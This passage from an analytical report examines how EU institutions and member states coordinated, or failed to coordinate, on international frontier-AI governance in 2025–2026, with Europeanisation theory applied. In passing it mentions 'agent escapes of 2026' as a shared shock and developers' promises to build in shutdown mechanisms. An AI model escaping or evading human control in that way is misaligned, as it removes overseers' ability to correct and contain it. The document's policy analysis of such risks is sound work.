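Unity was easier because the convention requires little of frontier developers. It sets out principles and lets each party decide how to apply them to private companies. It also exempts activities that protect national security and does not cover national defence. The convention takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members, and that had not happened by mid-2025.

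#### The G7 and the G20

The G7 is a group of seven large industrial democracies, including France, Germany and Italy. The EU attends every summit but is not counted as one of the seven and never holds the presidency. The EU is a full member of the G20, alongside the same three countries and others such as China, India and Brazil. Most of the other 24 member states can influence either group only through the EU's representatives or by lobbying France, Germany or Italy.

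EU finance ministers agree on a common line before they or the Commission go to G20 finance meetings. Preparation for talks on AI seems looser. The Commission planned to update the AI Board on international AI policy on 17 September 2026, according to a draft agenda and two diplomats cited by Politico. One of the diplomats said the talks would focus on work in the G7, the G20 and the UN. Governments learn from such an update what the Commission is doing, but it does not give the Commission a common line to present. The agenda also listed a technical briefing on recent AI incidents.

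The G7's main AI initiative is the Hiroshima process. *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* (da Mota, Hall and Osborne, 2025) describes its two voluntary tools: a 2023 code of conduct with eleven actions, and a 2024 questionnaire in which developers report incidents and how they handle risks. According to the paper, the process had more support from governments and leading American developers than any other transparency scheme. The paper suggests that governments make the reports compulsory for companies in their jurisdiction. The AI Act already requires similar information from developers of systemic-risk models, so the EU could offer the G7 a rule it has tried itself.

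Whether the G7 would want such a rule depends partly on who chairs it. The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026 and is due to take over the G7 presidency from France in 2027, when Britain takes over the G20. President Donald Trump told the UN in September that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*. A G7 that he chairs is therefore an unpromising place to propose such a rule.

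#### The AI summits

The host of each AI summit decides whom to invite, and the EU and its member states sign declarations separately. The EU and six member states signed the declaration at the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. At the Paris summit in February 2025, 61 countries signed the declaration, including Germany, Czechia and China, while the United States and Britain refused, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*.

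The Paris summit also shows how European speakers can share a message without preparing it together. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced investments of €200 billion for the EU, and French President Emmanuel Macron spoke of €109 billion for France. Both wanted to show that Europe welcomed investment. The announcements also competed, since an investor can put a given data centre in only one country.

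#### The network of AI safety institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes brings together bodies that test models. Its founding members in November 2024 were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It was still active in November 2026, when governments and companies agreed in Paris to build on its work, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

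The AI Office took part for the EU, and France joined separately, which makes sense because it has its own evaluators. The double membership does little harm as long as the members compare test methods, since two laboratories that measure the same thing differently can both learn from the comparison. It could become awkward if the network started to share findings about particular models. France might then hear about a problem directly, while Germany or Poland would have to wait for the AI Office to pass it on.

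| Setting | Who takes part for Europe | Who decides the line | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | The Commission, for the EU | The Council, when it authorises the talks | A treaty |
| G7 | France, Germany, Italy and the EU's two presidents | Each government, and the EU institutions for the EU | Voluntary codes and statements |
| G20 | The same, with the EU as a full member | The same | Statements |
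| AI summits | The EU and any member states the host invites | Each signatory | Political declarations |
| Network of AI institutes | The AI Office and France | The technical bodies | Shared test methods |

### What member states did with military AI

Governments that dislike the EU's position, or find the EU too slow, can raise a subject in another forum. Political scientists use the term "forum shopping" for choosing the venue most likely to produce the result a government wants.

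*The European Union's missing voice* (Javadi, Onderco and Vanhoonacker, 2025) compares the preferences of Austria, France, Germany and the Netherlands on military AI from 2019 to 2024 across four venues: the EU, the UN, the Political Declaration (voluntary principles that the United States launched in 2023) and REAIM (a series of summits on responsible military AI that began in The Hague the same year). It classifies the venues by how binding their results are, from soft principles to legal rules, and by who takes part, from governments alone to formats that also include other groups across borders.

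The four governments had different aims but still converged on flexible forums that only some states join. Austria, for example, has campaigned for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, whereas France and Germany suggested a political declaration in 2017. A forum that requires few commitments can suit all three because none has to give up its aim to join.

Javadi and colleagues think governments sidelined the EU on purpose. They doubt that its limited defence powers, the usual explanation, fully account for its absence, because the EU found ways to support Ukraine after 2022 and had taken part in other arms control forums. Their conclusion is plausible for the four countries, but the EU has 27 members. Three of the four are large or well connected enough to be welcome in small forums, while Latvia or Slovakia might prefer to work through the EU, where each has a guaranteed seat.

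#### Why civilian models may be different

The finding may not apply to civilian frontier models, mainly because the EU has already legislated on them, whereas it had no such law on military AI. A member state cannot join a treaty that gives developers duties that conflict with the AI Act, and a state that joins a voluntary forum must still apply the Act at home.

The Act gives the Commission powers over developers that no member state has, and these powers also give it something to offer abroad. A foreign government that wants to know what the EU has learned about a model will probably contact the AI Office before it contacts the Austrian or Dutch government. Voting rules matter too, because the need for unanimity in foreign and security policy makes outside forums more attractive there than in market regulation.

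These differences apply mainly to binding rules. A government that only wants to make a statement about frontier models is almost as free to do so as it is on military AI, and several made such statements in the autumn of 2026.

### Calls for a new institution

On 22 September 2026, two days before Costa's speech, 20 countries issued a joint statement at the UN on the risks of frontier models. Karadeglija names Finland, Germany and Ireland among the signatories. The 20 countries asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

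Costa's speech and the joint statement are compatible but differ in emphasis. According to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts*, Costa wanted the UN to play a central role through initiatives it had already begun, such as a planned Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The 20 countries that signed the statement wanted to consider something new with more specific tasks. Ireland signed while it held the Council presidency, but most member states apparently did not.

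#### Canada's Technology Stability Board

The best-known proposal for a new institution comes from Canada. In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a global "technology stability" body, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). He based the idea on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, described a more ambitious body that would evaluate AI models before their release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

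A board modelled on the Financial Stability Board would be quite different from one that tests AI models. The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, which apply its recommendations at home if they choose to. It does not inspect banks. A board that tests models would need staff, computing power and access to companies' systems. It would also overlap with the AI Office, which has legal powers that the board would lack.

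The EU has been friendly but vague about the proposal. Von der Leyen said Europe would work with Canada and others on model evaluation, early warnings and AI security, Narcity reports. In an open letter in November, civil society groups and others asked EU leaders to back the board explicitly, Uuk notes. The AI Act could allow some cooperation with such a board. It lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed on how to protect it.

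The financial model would not give Europe one representative either. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain sit on the Financial Stability Board, along with the Commission and the European Central Bank. A technology board with the same membership would have six or seven European seats, and 22 member states would have none of their own.

All this is still hypothetical. On 3 December, Solomon called the board urgent but did not directly answer when reporters asked whether it would definitely happen, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

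#### The Paris Call

France took a quicker route in early November, when Macron brought together about 50 people, including political leaders, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and the US treasury secretary. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating models, early warnings of serious incidents, and a public repository for non-sensitive test results. According to ABC Color, developers also promise to let qualified outsiders test their models and to build in ways to shut them down.

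The first signatories were ten companies and the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The six governments include three of the EU's 27 member states. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google or Meta. BetaKit adds that nobody had explained how the commitments would be enforced.

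The Paris Call looks like the forum shopping that Javadi and colleagues describe, with a small group of countries, soft commitments and company participation. It includes France and the Netherlands, two of their four cases. But it did not replace EU rules, because most of what the developers promised resembles what is already expected of them in Europe under the AI Act or its Code of Practice. The Call is useful to the EU in places where the Act does not apply. It may also help with liability, since the governments promised to clarify who pays for large-scale harm, and the Commission had withdrawn its own proposal for an AI liability law in 2025.

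### The leaders' meeting in Dublin

Costa invited the 27 leaders to Dublin in a letter dated 3 November 2026 (Costa, 2026, *Informal meeting of Heads of State or Government of 13 November 2026*). He wrote that "a first dedicated discussion, at leaders' level, is now needed" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*).

The programme had two guests. The leaders were to discuss competitiveness, critical dependencies, energy and investment with Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral. They were to discuss the wider effects of advanced AI, including those on children, elections and cybersecurity, with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has long warned about the technology. Hinton's session was also to cover Europe's contribution to international cooperation on the safety of advanced AI, according to dnoticias.pt's *Líderes reúnem-se na próxima semana em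 Dublin para debater Inteligência Artificial* (2026). Over lunch, the leaders would discuss what to do next.

The most concrete statements seem to have been about money. Von der Leyen said afterwards that technological sovereignty would take at least €500 billion of investment, and that the EU was mobilising about €30 billion for seven AI gigafactories, according to The Brussels Times. Stanciuc had written that morning that the gigafactories were held up by a dispute among member states over the next EU budget. On international safety, Costa said Europe's experience with the AI Act could help shape global standards, Infocom reports. He named the G7, the G20 and the UN as places to pursue this, but did not choose between them.

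Euronews' *Ukraine envoy row hijacks EU leaders' first AI summit* (2026) expected a dispute over who should speak for Europe in peace talks on Ukraine to dominate the leaders' day. They settled it, at least formally, and Costa announced that the EU institutions and a group of countries known as the E5 would form the European team.

On Ukraine, negotiations were under way and Europe risked having no seat, so the leaders had to decide who would go. There were no negotiations on frontier AI, so leaving the question open did no harm in November. If talks began at short notice, however, the leaders would lose time choosing a representative.

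### The push for a global agreement after the US midterms

The US midterm results encouraged Brussels to try again for a global agreement, though they did not prompt the Dublin meeting, because Costa's letter carries the date of the election. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, EU officials hoped a weakened Trump and public anger at technology companies would make a deal more likely. Von der Leyen saw an opening in working with Congress but said it would take time.

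She has reason to be cautious. The president negotiates treaties for the United States, and the Senate can approve one only with a two-thirds majority. Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to pass a law on frontier models over his veto. The new majorities can hold hearings, attach conditions to spending and draft laws for a later president. For the EU, an American law that resembles the AI Act is therefore a more realistic hope than a treaty, though neither is likely soon.

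A similar law would still help. If American developers had to give their own government the information that the Commission requests, they would have less reason to fight those requests in Europe. The two governments could then agree to recognise each other's tests without a global treaty. China would remain outside such an arrangement, though Brando Benifei of the European Parliament said in September that international cooperation needed both the United States and China.

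### The ministers' meeting of 1 December

The EU's telecoms ministers met in Brussels on 1 December, a few days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated his call to slow down the development of frontier AI. Anthropic had also announced that unreleased Claude models had solved some of the equations behind two new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Because of this announcement, several ministers talked about cybersecurity when journalists asked about AI safety.

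| Speaker | What they said | What it implies for international talks |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary (Zoltán Tanács) | The EU should start an international agreement; companies' voluntary promises are not enough | The EU proposes binding rules |
| France (Anne Le Hénanff) | Europe should play an important part in creating a framework | The EU takes part; the content stays open |
| Estonia (Liisa-Ly Pakosta) | AI propaganda and autonomous weapons need a global understanding | Talks reach beyond the AI Act |
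| Poland (Dariusz Standerski) | Legislation is no solution; invest in cybersecurity and automatic responses to threats | Practical cooperation on defence comes first |
| Germany (Karsten Wildberger) | Take the developers' calls for a slowdown seriously, but the decision is not Europe's to make | Others lead on the pace of development |
| Commission (Henna Virkkunen) | Governments and industry must coordinate closely on cybersecurity | Defence at home comes first |

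These are remarks to journalists, and most have reached the public through summaries of a single Politico report. A minister speaking briefly at the door may have left out the point that mattered most to their government. Standerski may also have meant that new EU laws do not stop hackers, in which case he could still support a treaty.

In accounts of the meeting, Greece's minister, Dimitris Papastergiou, wanted the EU to check the safeguards of AI systems without relying on what companies say, and suggested that the AI Office use the computing power of Europe's AI factories for this. Elisabeth Margue of Luxembourg asked for more resources and expertise, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Voices Support for Competitive European Satellite Solution, AI Cooperation* (2026). Both wanted to strengthen the EU in ways that do not require agreement from anyone outside Europe.

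#### Agreement on cooperation, but not on its content

In the statements UA.News reports, only Tanács clearly asked for a global AI safety pact, although the outlet summarises the day as EU ministers calling for one. Le Hénanff and Pakosta supported some form of international response, Standerski and Virkkunen wanted better defences, and Wildberger accepted the concern but declined to take the lead.

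How much they agree depends on what a pact would contain. All of them could probably agree to report serious incidents to each other, because this would serve both those who want a treaty and those who want better cybersecurity. Letting an international body stop a training run would divide them. Hungary has proposed giving the EU such a power, while Wildberger thinks Europe is in no position to decide on a slowdown when it is still trying to catch up. A ban on certain autonomous weapons would raise other problems, because the AI Act does not cover such weapons and a single government could block the EU's position.

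Germany signed the UN statement in September, joining a call for a new institution but not for a slower pace. In the same month, Canada and Germany announced that they would invest up to $300 million in safer AI, which the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero is to develop, according to CityNews. Germany seems willing to fund safety research and join a new body, as long as neither holds back European developers.

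#### Whether ministers adopted a text

Ministers apparently adopted no text on frontier AI that day. Chronicle.lu, relying on Luxembourg's digital policy department, says they "exchanged views" on how the EU could better anticipate, identify and reduce the risks of advanced AI. Virkkunen told the press afterwards that member states shared the aim of preparing European societies for the most advanced models, according to Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026). This broad aim does not specify what anyone has to do.

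The ministers also agreed a general approach on mobile satellite services, another item on the agenda. It was detailed enough to split a frequency band into three equal parts and say who may use each, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets path for satellite innovation to reshape emergency, military, rural services*. Greece did not support it, but the Council went ahead anyway. By contrast, the EU had no common position on frontier AI, although nobody seems to have objected to international cooperation.

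Tanács told the Hungarian news agency MTI that the EU had to go beyond studies and ministerial statements and take concrete measures. The first concrete measure towards a treaty would be a Commission request for authority to negotiate, and there was no public sign of one by early December.

Virkkunen was firmest about existing EU law, saying that developers may not continue to develop, sell or use a model if its systemic risk is unacceptable, and that the Commission would make full use of its powers. This goes further than the text of the Act, which requires developers to assess and reduce such risks but does not expressly require them to stop. The commitment not to proceed is in the Code of Practice, under which the developer judges whether the risk is acceptable. If the Commission enforced Virkkunen's reading against an American company, it would do more for an international standard than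 another declaration would, but it would also test how much trade conflict the governments are prepared to accept.

### Does the EU need an AI foreign policy?

The European Council on Foreign Relations argues in *Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy* (written around 2025) that the EU should stop treating AI mainly as a matter of domestic rules and investment. The think tank argues that the United States uses exports of chips and models to make allies dependent on American technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted AI chip exports to most EU member states, and the EU barely reacted. Trump later dropped the restrictions, but he or a successor could impose new ones.

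ECFR recommends that the EU identify what others cannot easily get elsewhere and trade it for computing power, access to the best models or security guarantees. The clearest example is the Dutch company ASML, which ECFR credits with 79% of the market for lithography, the process that prints the most advanced AI chips. Europe could also bargain with its factories and industrial data, for example by making access to the data conditional on signing the Code of Practice.

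The plan's main weakness is that the EU does not control most of these assets. The Dutch government decides on export licences for ASML's machines, and Dutch workers and shareholders would bear much of the loss if the EU withheld them. ECFR admits that the plan needs a broad consensus and that these losses could prevent one. Carrying out the threat would also hurt Europe, because ASML buys important components from the United States and European companies need the chips that its machines produce.

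Another objection is that the EU should have a policy but can't achieve much with one. Few developers want to give up 450 million potential customers, so the EU has influence over what they sell in Europe. It has much less influence over what they train in California or use only internally, where some of the greatest risks may arise. ECFR itself counted Mistral as the only frontier developer in the EU, and estimated that the EU's planned gigafactories and France's data centres would together provide around 2% of the world's computing power for AI. Wildberger's remark that a slowdown is not Europe's decision rests on the same reasoning.

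CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) draws a more modest conclusion from this weakness, that the EU should work with "middle powers" such as Britain, Canada and Japan to build an alternative to the US and Chinese approaches rather than copy either. It recommends combining moderate regulation with competition policy that keeps a few companies from dominating the market. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, though CERRE says they bear no responsibility for the content. Both would gain from lighter regulation but could lose from tougher competition policy, so the recommendation does not simply follow their interests.

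Like the EU, a coalition of middle powers would not include the countries where most frontier developers are based. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call even though their government did not, which suggests that commitments from companies could partly fill this gap. But a company can withdraw a commitment more easily than a state can leave a treaty, and Google and Meta did not sign.

Countries without a technology have helped to regulate it before. Ireland had no nuclear weapons when it sponsored the 1961 UN resolution that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty followed only in 1968, after the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a draft. If frontier AI takes a similar course, the EU cannot decide when the United States and China will want an agreement, but it can prepare the definitions, test methods and reporting rules that one would need. Its experience with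 the AI Act gives it a head start.

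## What Europeanisation research explains

National interests explain much of what the 27 governments have done about frontier AI, and the governments' views of their own roles explain a little more. Both explanations start from the national governments, whereas research on Europeanisation examines whether the EU has changed those governments, so that they now supervise AI, or argue about it abroad, in ways they would not have chosen outside the EU.

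### What Europeanisation means

The political scientist Robert Ladrech gave one of the first definitions of Europeanisation in 1994, describing an incremental process through which European politics and economics "become part of the organisational logic" of national politics (quoted in Tonra, *Europeanization*, 2015). The definition would cover officials in a national ministry who checked the EU's plans before drafting an AI bill, even though they weren't required to.

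Claudio Radaelli's widely cited definition of Europeanisation covers informal habits, styles of policymaking and shared beliefs as well as formal rules. These first take shape in EU policymaking and later enter national debates, institutions and policies. For example, the AI Office might develop a method for testing whether a model can help hackers, which Radaelli would call construction. National experts hearing about it in a sub-group of the AI Board would be diffusion, and one of their agencies then making it routine would be institutionalisation.

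A definition this broad can end up covering almost anything. Radaelli (2000), in *Whither Europeanization*, himself discusses the risk of "concept stretching", so it helps to separate the term from its neighbours:

- Integration is the building of EU institutions and the transfer of powers to them, such as the creation of the AI Office.
- Harmonisation is the alignment of national laws through EU rules, such as the Act's identical duties for model developers.
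- Convergence is a decline in the differences between states, whatever its cause.
- Europeanisation is the process by which the EU brings about change inside a state.

A state can therefore Europeanise without becoming more like its neighbours. Ireland divided supervision under the AI Act among 15 authorities. If another state gave the same work to a single regulator, both would have changed because of the EU, but they would still organise supervision quite differently.

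### Downloading, uploading and crossloading

Downloading means adapting to EU policy, as a state does when it sets up the authorities that the AI Act requires. Uploading means trying to turn a government's own preferences into EU policy, as Spain did in early 2026 when it proposed banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Crossloading means learning between states. Tonra credits Claudia Major as one of the first to call for including crossloading, in 2005, because national policy may change "within Europe" as well as "due to Europe".

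Uploading and downloading are connected because a government that gets its own rules adopted at EU level has less to change at home. This gives governments a reason to compete over whose rules the EU adopts. Börzel and Risse, in *Conceptualizing the Domestic Impact of Europe*, point out that no group of states wins every time. EU law therefore becomes a patchwork of national approaches, and every state has to adapt to parts of it. They argue that this includes France and Germany, contrary to what liberal intergovernmentalism implies about the largest states.

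### How misfit leads to change at home

Börzel and Risse argue that the EU changes a state only where EU and national arrangements don't match. A policy misfit exists where national rules or goals differ from the EU's. An institutional misfit is less direct, and arises where EU procedures clash with how a country distributes power. Austria's objection to the AI Office supervising police systems is a good example of an institutional misfit, because Austria wanted an independent national authority to supervise them.

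Misfit creates pressure for change, but Börzel and Risse argue that somebody in the country also has to act on that pressure. They describe two ways this can happen.

In one explanation, EU rules give some domestic groups new resources. Whether these groups succeed depends partly on the number of veto points, the places in a political system where opponents can stop a reform. When the EU liberalised road transport, German reformers used it to overcome opposition at home, while Italian trade unions and trade associations blocked change. Success also depends on supporting institutions. EU directives on equal pay helped women's organisations in Britain, where a public Equal Opportunities Commission gave them the means to use the directives. The directives had almost no effect in France, which had no such body.

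The other way is persuasion, in which experts or campaigners convince officials that a new way of doing things is right. This is easier in a political culture based on consensus. A network of central bankers and officials did this for the euro, and even Italy and Greece changed their monetary policy at considerable cost. According to Börzel and Risse, experts have most influence when policymakers are uncertain, the experts agree with each other, and the government has made their advice a regular part of its decisions.

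Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions. Policymakers are uncertain, and the Scientific Panel gives experts a formal role. But AI researchers disagree sharply about how dangerous the models are, so ministers can usually find an expert who supports what they already think.

The resulting change can be small, moderate or large. Börzel and Risse call it absorption when a state incorporates an EU policy without changing much, accommodation when it adds new arrangements to old ones, and transformation when it replaces the old ones.

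The two mechanisms lead to opposite expectations when the misfit is very large. If resources drive change, strong pressure should transform a state, provided the groups that benefit can act on it. If persuasion drives change, the state should resist strong pressure because the new ideas are too foreign, and only a crisis would break that resistance. Börzel and Risse concede that their evidence could not settle which is right.

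### Pace-setting, foot-dragging and fence-sitting

Börzel also distinguishes three strategies that governments follow in Brussels, based on their conduct in EU environmental policy. Pace-setters push for EU rules that resemble their own. Foot-draggers try to stop or delay costly rules, or at least get compensation for them. Fence-sitters do neither consistently and join whichever side offers them something. A government's choice depends on what it wants and whether it has the staff, money and expertise to pursue it.

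The categories describe the AI negotiations fairly well when applied to issues instead of countries. France, Germany and Italy were foot-draggers on foundation models in 2023. In 2026 Germany was a foot-dragger on industrial AI, but not on the AI Office's supervision of the largest model developers. Spain was a pace-setter on abuse material that year.

Fence-sitting is harder to identify. Of the 21 governments that commented on the Omnibus in February 2026, twelve took no position on the AI Office's wider role. Some may have been waiting for an offer, while others had no opinion or no staff available to write one. Hungary fits the theory even less well, because its proposal for a safety team made it a pace-setter even though it had no rules of its own to export and little capacity.

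### The application to foreign policy

Foreign policy is a difficult case for this research because the EU passes almost no binding law in the field and each government keeps a veto. Tonra cites Simon Hix and Klaus Goetz, who expected the EU to have at best a weak effect on national foreign policies.

Wong and Hill, in *National and European Foreign Policies*, apply the concept of Europeanisation to ten countries: Britain, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Poland, Slovenia and Spain. According to Tonra, they look for signs of uploading and downloading. A government is uploading if it uses the EU to raise its profile, influence its partners or shield a national policy. It is downloading if EU priorities move up its agenda, it puts reaching a common position first, and it reorganises its ministries to suit. Wong and Hill treat the exchange between states as socialisation that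 can gradually change how a country sees itself.

Most of these indicators have two possible explanations. A government may seek a common position because it calculates that 27 states carry more weight than one, or because its diplomats have come to think that acting together is proper. Hungary's proposal for a safety team, for example, counts as uploading under these indicators whatever the motive.

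### Why governments may move closer without becoming alike

Börzel and Risse expect "clustered convergence", in which some states grow more similar and others don't. The argument runs as follows:

1. EU rules and repeated contact between officials put pressure on governments to change.
2. The pressure differs, because some states' arrangements fit the EU's better than others'.
3. States under the same pressure respond differently, because they differ in capacity and interest.
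4. Governments therefore move closer to each other without becoming alike.

There is good evidence that member states differ in how well EU policies fit their existing institutions and in how they respond. Under the single currency, the twelve countries that then used the euro converged on low inflation and independent central banks, but they cut their deficits in very different ways. Italy, for example, raised a special "euro tax". When the EU liberalised telecommunications, all member states created independent regulators but designed them differently. Börzel and Risse found no case in which national structures had become completely uniform.

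The conclusion needs one more assumption, though. Suppose three states score 2, 6 and 8 for how closely their supervision matches an EU model, where 10 is a full match. If the top two each close half their gap to the model and the third does nothing, the scores become 2, 8 and 9. The states are then closer to the model on average, with the mean distance falling from about 4.7 to 3.7, but they differ more from each other, with the standard deviation rising from about 2.5 to 3.1.

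If only the state that started at 2 had closed half its gap, the scores would be 6, 6 and 8, and the standard deviation would have fallen to about 0.9. The argument therefore holds only if the states with the largest misfit are not also the slowest to adapt. That is doubtful for AI, because a state with no AI expertise has both a large gap and little capacity to close it. As states designated national authorities up to November 2026, they moved closer to what the Act requires but became less alike.

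### A regulation leaves little law to download

Much of the early research dealt with directives, which tell states what to achieve and leave them to write the national law, so researchers could compare 15 or 27 laws. The AI Act is a regulation, so there are no such national laws on model developers to compare, and its uniformity is weak evidence of Europeanisation. Börzel and Risse similarly argue that convergence in outcomes amounts to compliance and "is not particularly interesting to observe".

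Any interesting change must therefore be in institutions and diplomacy. A government might hire people who can evaluate models, create a routine for passing complaints to the AI Office, or ask its diplomats to agree on a position with the other 26 member states before they speak at the UN. Europeanisation could also show in what a government decides not to do. If a state gives up plans for its own model-testing laboratory because the AI Office already has one, the EU has changed that state's policy, but a researcher who counts new institutions will miss the change.

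France's evaluation institute, INESIA, complicates this further. It is the kind of new institution one would look for as a sign of Europeanisation, but the AI Act did not require it. Germany and Spain, which are subject to the same Act, have organised the work differently.

### What the mechanisms predict for frontier AI

The table compares the predictions with events up to early December 2026.

| Mechanism | Prediction | What happened | Result |
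|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading | States create the authorities the Act requires, in different forms | 11 of 27 had met the requirement by November 2026; Ireland uses 15 bodies | Borne out, with long delays |
| Downloading | States with few veto points adapt faster | Federal Austria and Belgium were late, but so was Hungary | Untested |
| Downloading | Governments agree on an EU line before speaking abroad | At least three signed the UN statement on frontier models and three the Paris Call without one | Contradicted |
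| Uploading | Governments that expect high costs try to change EU rules | France, Germany and Italy did so in 2023, and Germany in 2026 | Borne out |
| Uploading | Governments propose what they already do at home | Hungary proposed a safety team with no national counterpart | Contradicted |
| Uploading | Governments that shaped a rule adapt to it more easily | No comparison of the 27 states exists | Untested |
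| Crossloading | Governments change their policy after learning from others | Finland studied Dutch concerns about the AI Office, but no resulting change is public | Untested |
| Crossloading | Repeated contact makes views on supervising models more alike | Only one comparable set of written comments exists, from February 2026 | Untested |

Europeanisation research correctly predicted that states would create authorities and that governments would resist expensive rules, but these are its least informative predictions. States were legally required to create the authorities, and any theory of national interest would also predict the resistance. Neither result shows that the EU changed what a government wanted.

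Hungary is a single exception, and the theory could be saved by allowing that some governments upload policies for prestige rather than to reduce costs. That would be a real concession, because Börzel and Risse use those costs to explain why states compete to upload their policies.

The failure to agree on an EU line is more serious, because agreeing on a common position first is one of Wong and Hill's main signs of downloading. The failure also fits what Javadi and colleagues found on military AI, where four governments converged on forums outside the EU. Member states did not sign the Council of Europe's AI convention separately, but this was largely because of EU law. Where the law left governments free to act, several did so without waiting for the others.

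This doesn't necessarily mean that cooperation is breaking down. In *De-Europeanization and the Contestation of EU Foreign Policy*, Müller, Tonra and Smith observe that most research has looked for deepening cooperation, and they develop a framework for studying the reverse. Governments can be said to be withdrawing from common positions on frontier AI only if they once gave those positions priority. There is little sign that they ever did, so "not yet Europeanised" describes their conduct better than "de-Europeanised".

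Hungary missed the August 2025 deadline for choosing an authority. At the time, its governing party held two-thirds of the seats in a single-chamber parliament, so hardly anybody could have vetoed a decision. The delay suggests that lack of interest can slow adaptation as much as lack of agreement. A proper test would compare all 27 states and account for elections, since Hungary changed its government before the November 2026 count.

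### Other reasons why governments might become more alike

Even if a later survey finds that governments agree more on frontier models, the EU may not be the cause. The most obvious alternative is that these governments depend on the same few American models. Portugal and Finland, for example, may want the same information from OpenAI because their hospitals use the same software. If dependence is the cause, agreement should be strongest among the most dependent states and extend to dependent countries outside the EU. France, which has Mistral, should differ from the rest.

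Shared shocks could have a similar effect. ChatGPT's success in 2023 and the agent escapes of 2026 reached every government at about the same time. A shock should change positions suddenly everywhere, whereas learning through the AI Board should be gradual and start with its most active members. The ministers' remarks of 1 December 2026, which followed Anthropic's announcement on encryption, look more like a reaction to a shock.

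Pressure from Washington is another influence that governments share. *The European Union's Approach to Strategic Technology Governance* (Vanhoonacker, Christiansen and Lucenti, 2026) describes how the second Trump administration threatened tariffs over EU technology rules and sanctioned Thierry Breton, a former commissioner. It concludes that domestic concerns drove the AI Act at first, but that the approaches of the United States and China then shaped it considerably. Such pressure could make all governments more cautious, or divide those that export a lot to the United States from those that don't.

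Lobbying may also make governments more alike if companies make the same arguments in every capital. Vanhoonacker and colleagues cite a count by Bonnamy (2025), who identified 427 organisations that lobbied on the AI Act between 2020 and 2024 and 1,111 meetings between lobbyists and Commission cabinets or members of the European Parliament. Large American technology companies dominated among the lobbyists from outside the EU. The count measures lobbying in Brussels, not in the national capitals. Showing that lobbying had this effect on governments would require records of ministers' meetings in all 27 member states.

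The effect of lobbying is also disputed. Vanhoonacker and colleagues write that lobbying by Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Aleph Alpha kept general-purpose AI largely free of human rights checks and other safeguards. Their source is Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The claim seems too strong for frontier models, because the final Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks to fundamental rights. It is more plausible for smaller models.

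### Britain and Norway as comparisons

Comparisons with countries outside the EU can help separate these causes. Britain uses the same American models, saw the same incidents and hears from the same companies, but it left the EU in 2020. Norway is not a member either, but it belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), through which it adopts EU internal-market laws without a vote in the Council, and it sits on the AI Board as an observer.

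| | EU members | Norway | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of American models, shared shocks, lobbying | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU internal-market law | Yes | Yes, once added to the EEA Agreement | No |
| Regular contact through the AI Board | Yes | As an observer | No |
| Vote on EU law | Yes | No | No |

If the EU members, Norway and Britain all moved in the same direction by the same amount, the causes they share would be enough to explain the change. If Norway moved with the EU members but Britain didn't, EU law or contact through the Board would be the better explanation. Suppose member states' scores for strict supervision rose from 3 to 6, while Britain's rose from 3 to 5. The EU could then account for about one of the three points, assuming that Britain shows what would have happened without it.

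So far, the comparison suggests that governments did not need the EU to prompt their interest in testing frontier models. Britain set up a state institute for this in 2023, more than a year before France announced INESIA. The EU mainly added legal power, though Britain tested Anthropic's Mythos without such power.

Three of the 27 EU member states were among the first signatories of the Paris Call, and so was Norway, which is not a member. EU membership therefore did not decide who joined. These four governments may have had closer ties to France or more interest in the subject, but four cases are too few to tell.

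Neither country is a clean comparison. British companies that sell models in the EU must follow the AI Act, and the British institute exchanges test methods with the AI Office in the international network. Some EU influence therefore reaches Britain, which would make the EU's effect look smaller than it is. Britain was also a member for 47 years and may have kept habits from that time.

Europeanisation research also covers countries outside the EU. Tonra names Norway, Switzerland and Iceland as states that have adapted to the EU without joining. *How Europe hits home* (2004) compares direct and indirect Europeanisation in Switzerland, looking at decision-making institutions, conflict among elites and the distribution of domestic power. Direct Europeanisation comes from agreements with the EU, while in the indirect kind a country adjusts on its own, usually because its companies sell in the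 EU. On AI, Norway would be mainly a case of direct Europeanisation, and Britain one of indirect Europeanisation.

### Whether the concept assumes its own cause

Moumoutzis (2011) criticises research on the Europeanisation of foreign policy for assuming that the EU causes national policies to change, when it should prove this. When a country's policy moves closer to the EU's, researchers call the change Europeanisation without ruling out other causes. Moumoutzis recommends defining the term more narrowly, as the incorporation of EU norms, practices and procedures at the national level. He also argues that the misfit model, in which differences between EU and national policy create pressure to change, doesn't apply to foreign policy.

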